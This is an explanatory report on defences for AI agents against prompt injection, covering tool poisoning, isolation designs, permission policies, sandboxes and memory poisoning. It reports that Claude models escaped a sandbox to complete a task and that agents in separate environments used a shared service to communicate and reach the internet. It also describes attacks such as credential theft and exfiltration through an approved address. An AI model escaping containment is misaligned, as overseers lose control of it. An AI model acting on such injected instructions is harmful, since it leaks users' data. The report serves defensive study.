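The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A developer offers one or more tools through an MCP server. The agent's application requests a list of these tools from the server and adds each tool's name, description and input schema to the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the application sends the call to the server and adds the response to the context.

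*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies three pieces of text that the server passes to the model word for word. The model reads the tool's description when it plans, the descriptions of the inputs when it fills in the arguments, and the response after the call. MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a tool's description. A schema gives less protection than it might seem to, because it contains free text from the tool's developer.

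*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that the model treats a tool's description as trusted context, so whoever writes the description can steer the model. Steering the model this way is known as tool poisoning. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP attacks and defences, notes that the harm may come through a different, legitimate tool. It also lists servers that copy a trusted tool's name and servers that return false data in a valid format.

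Anthropic distinguishes between local and remote tools. A company can read a local tool's code and keep it at a chosen version, so the tool won't change without the company's knowledge. The operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the user approves it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the remote tools in its own directory, and advises people to treat all others as untrusted and try them on fake data first.

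Local tools have risks of their own. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs local MCP servers outside the virtual machine that contains its code, and treats them like any other software the user installs. A tool with secure code can also fetch unsafe data. For example, a connector to the code-sharing site GitHub can pass every security check and still load a project description that contains a prompt injection.

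### How IsolateGPT separates apps

Wu and colleagues designed IsolateGPT to keep apps apart much as a browser keeps websites apart. Each app runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own language model instance and memory. Spokes can communicate only through a central hub, which also receives the user's requests. Ordinary code passes the messages at both ends, so prompt injection can't manipulate this step.

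Suppose a user asks the assistant to email John Doe a report from a cloud drive:

1. A planning model in the hub reads the request and the descriptions of the available apps. It chooses the email app to do the job and the cloud drive app to help.
2. The hub starts a spoke for the email app. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any stored data the app needs.
3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. It has a list of functions that apps can offer, but doesn't know which apps the user has installed. The spoke asks the hub for a function that fetches files.
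4. The hub replies with the format for the request and the response. It uses temporary identifiers instead of app names.
5. The email spoke sends its request in that format. The hub shows it to the user and, if the user agrees, passes it to the cloud drive's spoke.
6. The response comes back through the hub, again with the user's permission.
7. The assistant asks the user before it sends the email, because it can't undo that action.

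The hub also checks each request for help against the plan it made at the start. If the email app's request is outside the plan, the permission dialog includes a warning.

The software drops any message that doesn't fit the format. It could also check simple types such as dates by itself, but a person needs to read free text. An exchange between two apps can require the user's consent three times: for the function, the request and the response. Users can grant permission for longer periods so that they are asked less often.

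The two ride-hailing apps don't need each other's data, so the hub doesn't connect them. An extra spoke with no app of its own collects and compares both fares.

### What isolation stopped and what it cost

To test this design, Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and VanillaGPT, both using GPT-4. They took 1,054 from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains an injection, and added 544 aimed at data the assistant itself stores. 20.2% of the attacks succeeded on VanillaGPT, while 7.6% got as far as a permission dialog on IsolateGPT, and every one of those dialogs carried a warning.

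Up to 7.6% of the attacks could still succeed if a user approved every request. In the later study of Claude Code, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. A specific warning might make people more careful, but the test that produced the 7.6% figure measured how often the dialog appeared, not how people responded to it.

IsolateGPT and VanillaGPT both gave the right final answer to every request that needed one app or several independent apps, and to 95% of requests in which apps had to exchange data. The table gives the average time per request.

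| Type of request | Requests | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT added less than 30% overhead for 78 of 103 requests (75.73%). But 42 of the 103 needed no app, so there was nothing to isolate. Requests that used several apps, where isolation matters most, took about twice as long on average. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run in a sample of a tenth of the requests.

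The delay might be shorter in regular use, because the test started every spoke from scratch. But the test also granted all permissions automatically, so the times don't include how long a user would take to read the dialogs.

IsolateGPT is designed only to keep an attack on one app from reaching other apps. It isn't meant to stop the attack within that app, so a hostile email can still take over the email app's model and misuse whatever the app can do without asking the user.

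### How apps still influenced the hub

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) found that IsolateGPT didn't fully isolate apps from one another. They describe a model in the system's hub that reads each app's output and decides which app to run next. An app can therefore affect the others through this model without contacting them.

The demonstration used two ride-hailing apps, one of them malicious. In one case, the malicious app's output made the hub's model abandon the request before the other app had run, and the user got a vague error message instead of a fare. In another, the output made the model report a falsely high fare for the rival. The malicious app's description could also make the planning model leave the rival out, so the user saw only one fare and had no sign that anything was missing.

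Wu and colleagues had tested a very similar attack on fares and reported that it failed. They argued that an app's instructions have no effect outside its own spoke. But some model has to read both apps' answers to compare them, which puts the two apps in a shared context again. If the answers can contain free text, they can also contain instructions.

Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has reviewed the apps' descriptions before the hub reads them, and the attack through the description exploits this assumption. They also say that an attacker might trick users into installing an app from outside the official store, and nobody may have reviewed that app.

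Li and colleagues illustrate each weakness with an example but don't give success rates, so it isn't clear how reliably these attacks work.

### Planning without knowing which apps exist

ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, keeps the apps' text away from the model that plans. CaMeL's privileged model also writes a program before it reads any data, but it relies on descriptions of the available tools. ACE's planner doesn't see those either:

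1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It invents placeholder apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text, and writes a short program that uses them.
2. ACE narrows the installed apps down to those with similar descriptions. Another model then compares each placeholder with one installed app at a time. If they match, it writes code to convert the inputs and outputs.
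3. Ordinary software checks where the program would send data and rejects any version that breaks the rules.
4. ACE runs each app in its own container, with only the access that the app needs. It checks that each output has the right data type and doesn't show it to the models that plan.

The matching model processes one installed app at a time, so an app's description can't cause a rival to be excluded, though it can still misrepresent its own app.

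If several apps could fill the same role, ACE prefers the plan that needs less access. It collects all the privileges that a plan's apps require into a set R, and prefers plan Y to plan X only if:

R(Y) ⊂ R(X)

ACE chooses a plan that needs access to files and the network over one that also needs control of the system. If one plan needs access only to files and the other only to the network, neither plan's set of permissions contains the other's, so ACE picks at random.

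The check on data uses labels, as FIDES does, but it happens before the program runs. For an app with clearance f that receives data with labels x₁ to xₙ, the rule is:

x₁ ⊔ x₂ ⊔ … ⊔ xₙ ⊑ f

An app's clearance must cover everything that went into the data it receives. If a program loads bank details labelled "financial" and passes them to an email app cleared only for "personal" data, ACE rejects the program. The check covers every branch, including those that wouldn't run, so it can catch the kind of leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. For loops, ACE repeats the analysis until the labels stop changing, because data may reach a forbidden place only after several rounds of the loop.

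### ACE's tests and costs

ACE blocked all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks and the three attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT. The InjecAgent test counted an attack as successful if the assistant called the attacker's app. ACE chooses its apps before any of them returns anything, so the perfect score follows from the design. The test doesn't measure protection against false answers, and a malicious ride-hailing app could still misreport its own fare.

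ACE's usefulness depended heavily on the models it used. With GPT-4o writing the plan and o3-mini matching the apps, ACE chose the right app and ran it without an error in 75.2% of cases. With GPT-4o in both roles, it did so in 47.2%. Li and colleagues didn't test an unprotected assistant on the same measure, so these figures don't show how much the defence reduces usefulness.

Some of the failures happen because the planner can't see the installed apps. In one case, a user asked for "my future flight". The planner invented an app that searches for future flights, but the installed app searched existing reservations, and the matching model classified the two as incompatible. An ordinary assistant could have read the installed app's description and worked out what the user meant.

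Users must label the sensitivity of all their data, including each request, and ACE won't detect leaks of data they mislabel. ACE handles only single requests, without follow-up questions, and only standalone apps. Li and colleagues give no running times.

### Permissions for each tool call

IsolateGPT and ACE limit how apps influence one another. Another approach is to limit what each tool call may do, whatever led the model to make it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do this with a list of rules that ordinary software checks before every call. A rule has this form:

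allow or forbid [tool] when [conditions on the arguments], otherwise [fallback]

A rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to "alice". The software applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error so that the agent can try something else.

Nobody can write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and revises it as the agent works. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email:

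1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack. This expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the account name, "alice". The model limits the Slack rule to that recipient, which takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
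4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the attempt.

The model that revises the policy may read the hostile message too, so Progent doesn't rely on its judgement alone. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and P′ is the proposed policy, the change takes effect automatically only if:

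A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, performs this check. Even an attacker who fully controls the revisions can only shrink the agent's permissions unless someone approves an expansion.

### How well the permissions worked

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, with little change in usefulness. The AgentDojo results leave out two attacks that only try to make the agent recommend a particular hotel.

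In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to represent a careless user. The guarantee about shrinking permissions therefore did not affect the results, which mostly show that the model wrote good policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy, without revisions, reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a reviewer removed unsuitable rules, no attacks succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed this reviewer understood security well. Only 6% of the revisions were expansions, so a real user would have few to approve.

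Progent's rules limit the arguments an agent can pass to a tool. A simpler defence asks a model which tools the task needs and removes the rest. It let more attacks through than Progent and reduced the agent's usefulness more, because it can only block a tool completely or allow it with any arguments.

Three attacks designed to make the model loosen Progent's policy raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. Most attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 already failed without a defence, and Progent lowered their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

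Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without changing the agent's code by placing it between the agent and its MCP servers. But calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through MCP, so Progent can't check them in this setup.

### Misuse within the rules

A permission rule can't stop an attack that needs no more access than the task itself. As with a fixed plan, an injection could still falsify the summary that goes to Slack, and a deceptive listing could influence which hotel an agent books.

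A rule also identifies a tool by its name. Most of the attacks that beat Progent on ASB used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without already knowing which tools to trust. A remote tool that changes after approval is a harder problem, because it can keep its name and still match the rule.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them. It also warns that a hostile tool result may cause a policy update that loosens the limits. Progent's solver detects such a change, but the change still takes effect if the user approves.

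Misuse of this kind is hard to find afterwards. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log records only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

### Official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand, also warns about excessive access. It describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker gains the agent's privileges by compromising a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent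 took the actions.

The agencies recommend giving each agent the least access its task requires, issuing temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and having software check authorisation on every request. In another of their scenarios, a customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who later takes over its scheduling component can still use the old approvals, and poor separation lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

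To prevent this kind of spread, the guidance recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. High-risk agents should have their own domains, and agents shouldn't be able to edit logs or change their own privileges.

For third-party tools, the agencies recommend an allowlist of tools and versions that the organisation checks regularly. They also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Listing versions works well for local code but gives less protection with a remote tool, because the operator may change the tool's behaviour without changing its version number.

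The guidance gives no measurements of how well these steps work or what they cost. Its general advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive, which is more cautious than any of the designs above. That would probably rule out an assistant that reads a company's email.

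## What do sandboxes and network limits stop when the model has been deceived?

A permission rule works well for a tool that does one thing, but a coding agent's main tool runs any command the model writes. One command can read files, start other programs and contact a server. Nobody could list every harmful command in advance, so developers also restrict the environment the commands run in.

A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Egress control limits what data may leave the sandbox and where it may go. Conventional software enforces both, so they apply regardless of what the model outputs.

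### Keeping credentials outside

If a password or access token is inside the sandbox, its safety depends partly on the model refusing to reveal it. If it's outside, a deceived model has nothing to reveal. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes how the web version of Claude Code protects access to a user's GitHub account:

1. Each session runs in a sandbox on a server. The program that manages versions of the code receives only a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy, which relays its traffic.
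2. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks this credential and the request itself, for example to make sure that the code is going to the right branch.
3. The proxy adds the real access token and passes the request on.

A deceived agent can still send bad code to that branch, but it can't steal the token and use it elsewhere. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, secrets are available while the system installs software, and the system removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

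Limits on files and on the network depend on each other. A deceived agent with open network access could send out any private key it can read, and one with open access to files could change the system's settings to give itself a network connection.

All of this assumes the boundary has no gaps. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved, and warns that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to block.

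### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's May 2026 account compares three products that differ in what the agent needs to access and how well the typical user can supervise it.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Temporary container on a server | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What the agent's code can reach | Files in the current session | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, approved addresses | Folders the user connects, approved addresses |
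| Who must supervise | Nobody has to approve commands | A user who understands shell commands | Nobody has to approve commands, but someone must choose the folders and settings |
| Damage still possible | Lost or altered session files | A damaged project, or a leak through an approved address | Damaged folders, or a leak through an approved address |

When claude.ai runs code, it uses a container, which gives a program its own files and restricts its access to the machine underneath. The container's files last only for the session, and the code can't touch the user's computer. Anthropic is therefore mainly concerned with protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart from one another. The agent is less useful to the user under this design because it has no lasting workspace.

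Anthropic calls the blast radius of this design minimal. That is reasonable for code that runs in the container, but claude.ai can also call connectors to outside services, and the container doesn't limit what an agent does through them.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the user's computer. Most of its users are developers, who can usually tell what a command will do, so Anthropic at first relied on their approval. But users approved about 93% of requests, which Anthropic took as a sign of approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

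A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. However, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox built on Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, and bubblewrap, an established Linux tool. Commands inside the sandbox can write only to the project folder and have no network access by default, and any program they start inherits the same limits. The agent can then run most commands without asking, which cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

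Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a page in the Claude Code documentation, lists several gaps. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, which may include files that hold credentials. The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude's built-in file tools, which rely on permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude can ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. A company can change the settings to prevent these last two exceptions.

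The user therefore still has to supervise. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. That may be a better use of their attention, but it depends on their noticing when something goes wrong. Anthropic expects problems to become harder to notice as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

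### A virtual machine for office workers

Cowork is for general office work. Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge shell commands, so it put the agent in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The software that runs the virtual machine, called a hypervisor, keeps the virtual machine apart from the real computer.

The virtual machine can access only two kinds of files on the computer: those in folders the user connects and those in Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the machine, which gets a limited token for each session. Users can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. A deceived agent could still ruin or leak whatever is in a connected folder, and any connectors the user adds give it access to more.

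In the first version, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it could grant an exception. Claude Code does have such a program, which decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click could get the program to run something outside the sandbox.

But any fault during start-up made this version of Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts that code.

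According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent now also acts outside the virtual machine, where it reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. Anthropic's permission software enforces the limits on these actions, so if that software has a flaw, the hypervisor won't contain the damage.

### Settings that took effect too early

A sandbox can't protect the user from code that runs before the sandbox applies. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project act before the user agreed to trust it.

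When a developer opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. In the clearest of the three cases, it had already read the project's settings, which could include commands that run automatically, so the project's author could run code on the developer's computer before the developer answered. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it reads or runs anything of this kind. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records a case from October 2025.

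GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (March 2026) describes the same kind of mistake happening again. A version of Claude Code read a project's settings before deciding whether to ask the user to trust it, so a hostile project could use its settings to skip the question and relax the agent's permissions. Anthropic's account, published two months later, covers only the earlier reports. It advises developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. The advice is sensible, but developers have to remember it every time they add a setting.

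### A request from a deceived employee

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an attacker could reach Claude Code through its user. The researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with instructions to paste into the agent. Among routine steps, the instructions told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the instructions. When Anthropic repeated the request 25 times, the agent sent out the credentials 24 times.

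Because the request came from the user, the defences inside the model had nothing to detect, and Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop such a theft. A limit on file access should keep the model from reading the credentials, and egress control should block the outgoing message whatever the reason for sending it.

Claude Code's default sandbox does only part of this. It lets commands read the credentials unless someone has excluded the folder that holds them. It blocks connections to new addresses but then asks the user whether to allow them, and an employee who thinks a colleague needs the result may well agree. Administrators can prevent this by having the software refuse unlisted addresses without asking.

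After the test, someone shared the instructions that had worked on Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked the instructions up.

### Data that left through an approved address

Cowork needs Anthropic's servers to work, so they are on its allowlist, the list of addresses it may contact. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that a hostile document could make Cowork send a user's files out through those servers, The Decoder reported. The attack worked even on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

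The document contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded the files to that account. The virtual machine and the egress filter both worked as intended, and the filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a list of places the agent may contact, but now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. A single address can offer many functions, such as storing files or publishing pages, and may offer them to anyone with an account. A filter that checks only the address can't allow one function and block another, or distinguish the user's account from an attacker's. For example, an agent may need a code-sharing site to download software, but the same site accepts uploads. Anthropic warns in its documentation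 that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data leave. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't check what a message contains.

To repair the flaw in Cowork, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to Anthropic's servers and rejects any request without that machine's own session token. The check has to happen there because, at the server, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other program. The fix covers only one address, so anyone who allows another has to work out what an attacker could do with it.

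Anthropic credits the discovery to an outside report. The Decoder says Anthropic knew of the weakness in the claude.ai chat before it released Cowork, and allegedly hadn't fixed it.

A permitted service can also connect sandboxes to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in research environments that should have been separate used a shared internal service to communicate and reach the internet.

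### The parts that failed

Across its three products, Anthropic found that components it had built itself failed, while the established ones, the hypervisors and gVisor (the software behind claude.ai's containers), did not. The failure at the approved address was in a proxy that Anthropic had written. Anthropic attributes the difference to the years skilled attackers have spent testing the established components.

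SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws that fit the same pattern and that Anthropic's account leaves out. Both were in the network controls Anthropic built for Claude Code. One made a setting that should have blocked all outgoing traffic allow all of it, until it was fixed in November 2025. The other let the proxy approve a connection to a server that wasn't on the allowlist, because the proxy and the operating system interpreted the same address differently. That flaw lasted from October 2025 until the end of March 2026.

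Aonan Guan, who reported the second flaw, objected that Anthropic hadn't mentioned it in its release notes. He also pointed out that users affected by the first flaw had no way of knowing that their sandbox was effectively off. Anthropic replied that its own team had found and fixed the second flaw before his report, and that the repair was in its public code.

Age may be only part of the explanation. A hypervisor enforces a fairly simple rule about which memory and devices a program can use. Cowork's proxy needed a more complicated rule, because whether an upload is legitimate depends on whose account receives it. No standard component could have checked that, so Anthropic had to write its own. Anthropic's advice to be wary of custom components is good, but developers can't always follow it.

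The evidence also comes mostly from the company that sells the products. Anthropic chose which failures to describe and measured the 93% and 84% figures itself. Willison, who often complains that sandbox products are poorly documented, called the account a "fantastic overview", but he was judging the explanation and hadn't tested the boundaries.

### How OpenAI contains Codex

OpenAI's published design for Codex resembles Claude Code's and also relies on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. On a developer's own computer, Codex can read most files and write to the project folder, but it cannot use the network unless the user permits it.

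One difference concerns the project's own settings. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. Even then, it keeps its settings and the project's version history read-only, though it can write elsewhere in the folder. This makes it harder for a deceived agent to plant settings that take effect in a later session.

Windows had no equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap that suited a coding agent, so OpenAI had to build its own sandbox, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. AppContainer is for programs whose needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent uses whatever tools a task requires. A throwaway virtual machine would have given stronger isolation, but Codex has to work with the developer's real files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include the virtual machine feature.

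The first version of OpenAI's sandbox blocked the network by changing settings that common programs consult before they connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because any program could ignore the settings, including harmless ones that make their own connections. The redesign runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. It was the main design by June 2026, when InfoQ (2026) described it. Unlike the first version, it needs administrator rights during setup. OpenAI replaced its weak, home-made network block with an established component, which supports Anthropic's conclusion.

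OpenAI (2026) also describes how its own staff use Codex. The network policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An automatic reviewer can approve low-risk requests. The published example policy allows all of OpenAI's addresses, so Anthropic's point about functions applies there too. OpenAI gives no approval rates or test results for these designs, so the two companies' accounts don't show which agent is better contained.

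When applying its domain rules, Codex checks whether an approved name leads to a private network, but the name could be changed to lead to one after the check. OpenAI acknowledges that the check reduces this risk without removing it, and advises anyone who expects such an attack to add controls at a lower level of the network.

### What containment costs

Anthropic describes sandboxes as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who need it have to let it run outside. Anthropic rates setting up the sandbox on macOS as minimal effort and running the agent in a virtual machine as high effort.

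Isolation also hides the agent's activity from a company's own security team. Many organisations install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process, and the software can't inspect what happens inside. Administrators can export a record of events to review later, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Anthropic's audit logs for business customers also omit Cowork's activity.

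OpenAI's staff can use endpoint alerts to see when Codex has done something unusual. They combine the alerts with Codex's own logs, which record the user's request, the approvals and the tool results. An AI agent reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. This helps to explain what Codex did, but the tool results may contain the text that deceived it, so the investigating agent may have to read that text too.

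The strictest limits remove much of what makes an agent useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing requests. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, it also turns off ChatGPT's agent and deep research features. OpenAI warns that data may still leak through apps the user has enabled. The setting also doesn't keep out hostile text, so an instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

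## How is an agent's long-term memory separated and checked?

Ending a session can clear a sandbox, but long-term memory is meant to persist. If the office assistant saves a hostile instruction from an email, that instruction can take effect long after the email has gone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the first session contains only an ordinary save and the later one only an ordinary read, so a defence that examines each session separately can't connect the two.

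An agent's long-term memory may include a list of facts about its user, notes it has written, or a searchable store of documents and old conversations. Anthropic also counts the instruction files that Claude Code loads with a project, the folders a user connects, and the files that scheduled agents keep between runs. Hostile text in any of these can load again each time the agent starts, so Anthropic expects classifiers will need to check for it at the start of a session.

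Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested how long such text stays dangerous. An email assistant read one hostile email and saved its instruction to wait until the user mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and then send the user's message to the attacker. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defence, the attack still worked in 80% to 100% of runs after 100 harmless sessions, depending on the type of memory. Applications often load memories into the developer's standing instructions, which models prioritise over tool results. A defence that checks only tool results would miss memories loaded this way.

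### Saving, retrieving and acting

An attack through memory succeeds only if the agent saves the hostile text, retrieves it later and acts on it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages separately for five memory systems. It joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences, ran each task as a new session, and added hostile text to one tool result in the first session. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences whose tasks all come from the same setting, such as banking.

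| Memory system | Runs that saved hostile text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions that acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Mem0 uses a model to extract facts before saving, which probably removed some of the hostile text. Graphiti saved the text almost every time, but its searches return short facts rather than full records, and those facts often left out the instruction.

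When Yang and colleagues had a model tailor the hostile text to each system, the share of later sessions that acted on it rose to 46.3% with Letta and 44.0% with A-MEM, but only to 9.3% with Graphiti. The ranking isn't fixed, because Letta never acted on the text in a test where the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations.

### Memory that changes the choice of tools

A harmful memory entry can look like a preference. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies "memory control flow attacks", in which a stored instruction changes which tools an agent uses in later tasks, or in what order. For example, an agent might transfer money before running the audit that should come first.

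The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common toolkits for building agents. They chose 36 tools from each toolkit and made a safe and a risky version of each tool. After planting a preference in the agent's memory, they cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task, so that the preference could affect it only through memory.

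The agents chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of tests, even though its description marked it as harmful. They broke a required order of steps in 52.8% to 69.4% of tests. With an empty memory or harmless entries, they did neither. The planted preference also affected other kinds of task and still worked after more than 30 rounds. Correcting the agent in conversation didn't help, because the entry stayed in memory and the agent retrieved it again for the next task.

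These agents had instructions to put stored preferences ahead of their default guidelines, which made the attack easier. But when Xu and colleagues removed those instructions, the attack success rate fell only to 94.4% for two of the models and stayed at 100% for the third. An agent that follows a stored preference is using its memory as intended, but it has no reliable way to check whose preference it is.

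### Storing an instruction and obeying it

A model that saves a hostile instruction may never act on it. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, measures the two separately over four sessions:

1. The user asks the agent to find compliance rules in a document store and save them. The store contains planted documents, one of which tells the agent to forward outgoing email to an outside address.
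2. The agent does an unrelated task.
3. The agent does another unrelated task.
4. The user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker.

The software clears the conversation between sessions but keeps the memory and the document store. The store held only three documents, two of them hostile, so the agent was almost certain to find the instruction.

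Leong first compared six defences on nine open models, all chosen because they tended to save the instruction. On the seven models with reproducible results, five defences stopped no attacks. Two of these checked only the user's request, but the hostile text came from a document. Two others checked the documents, using a small classifier and a small language model, but didn't flag the planted text. The fifth added security rules to the prompt. The sixth removed the tool for recalling saved facts and stopped every attack on these seven models.

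The document checks may have failed because the models doing them were too weak. When Leong had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge documents, each flagged the main planted document in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms. But the test used only one hostile document and ten harmless ones.

A second experiment changed what the agent could do in the last session. The table gives the attack success rate for two OpenAI models.

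| Condition in the last session | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal access to memory | 100% | 100% |
| Recall tool removed | 0% | 74.7% |
| Recall tool and list of saved entries removed | 17.2% | 45.0% |
| Recall tool present but returns nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Recalled text marked as not validated | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt forbids acting on remembered rules | 100% | 0% |
| Recall tool and document search removed | 0% | 0% |

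Marking the text as unvalidated made no difference. The prohibition worked every time on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-4.1-mini. Removing the recall tool stopped GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5.1 often searched the document store again and found the original instruction. In separate tests, hosted models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI also made up for the missing tool by going back to the documents. A restriction on memory is reliable only if it covers every tool that can retrieve the same text.

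A programming error in the earlier version of the study makes some of these figures less certain than others. The software passed the wrong inputs to the memory tool, which saved the name of the rule but not the rule itself. This made models look much safer than they were. GPT-5.1 leaked the email in 10 of 10 runs with the error fixed, and in none when it was put back. Leong withdrew the conclusions that leading models rarely act on stored instructions and that removing the recall tool increases the risk.

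Leong then repeated the tests for normal access, the "not validated" mark and the prohibition. The table's other four rows come from the older data, in which the first session still had the error. Those rows show how GPT-5.1 got around the missing tool, but how much the results differ from normal access is uncertain.

Leong also retested 29 hosted models after the fix. Seven leaked the email in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so less often. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 often saved the instruction but leaked nothing in 40 runs each. But the user had asked only for a draft, and these models sent almost no email. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, they leaked it in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

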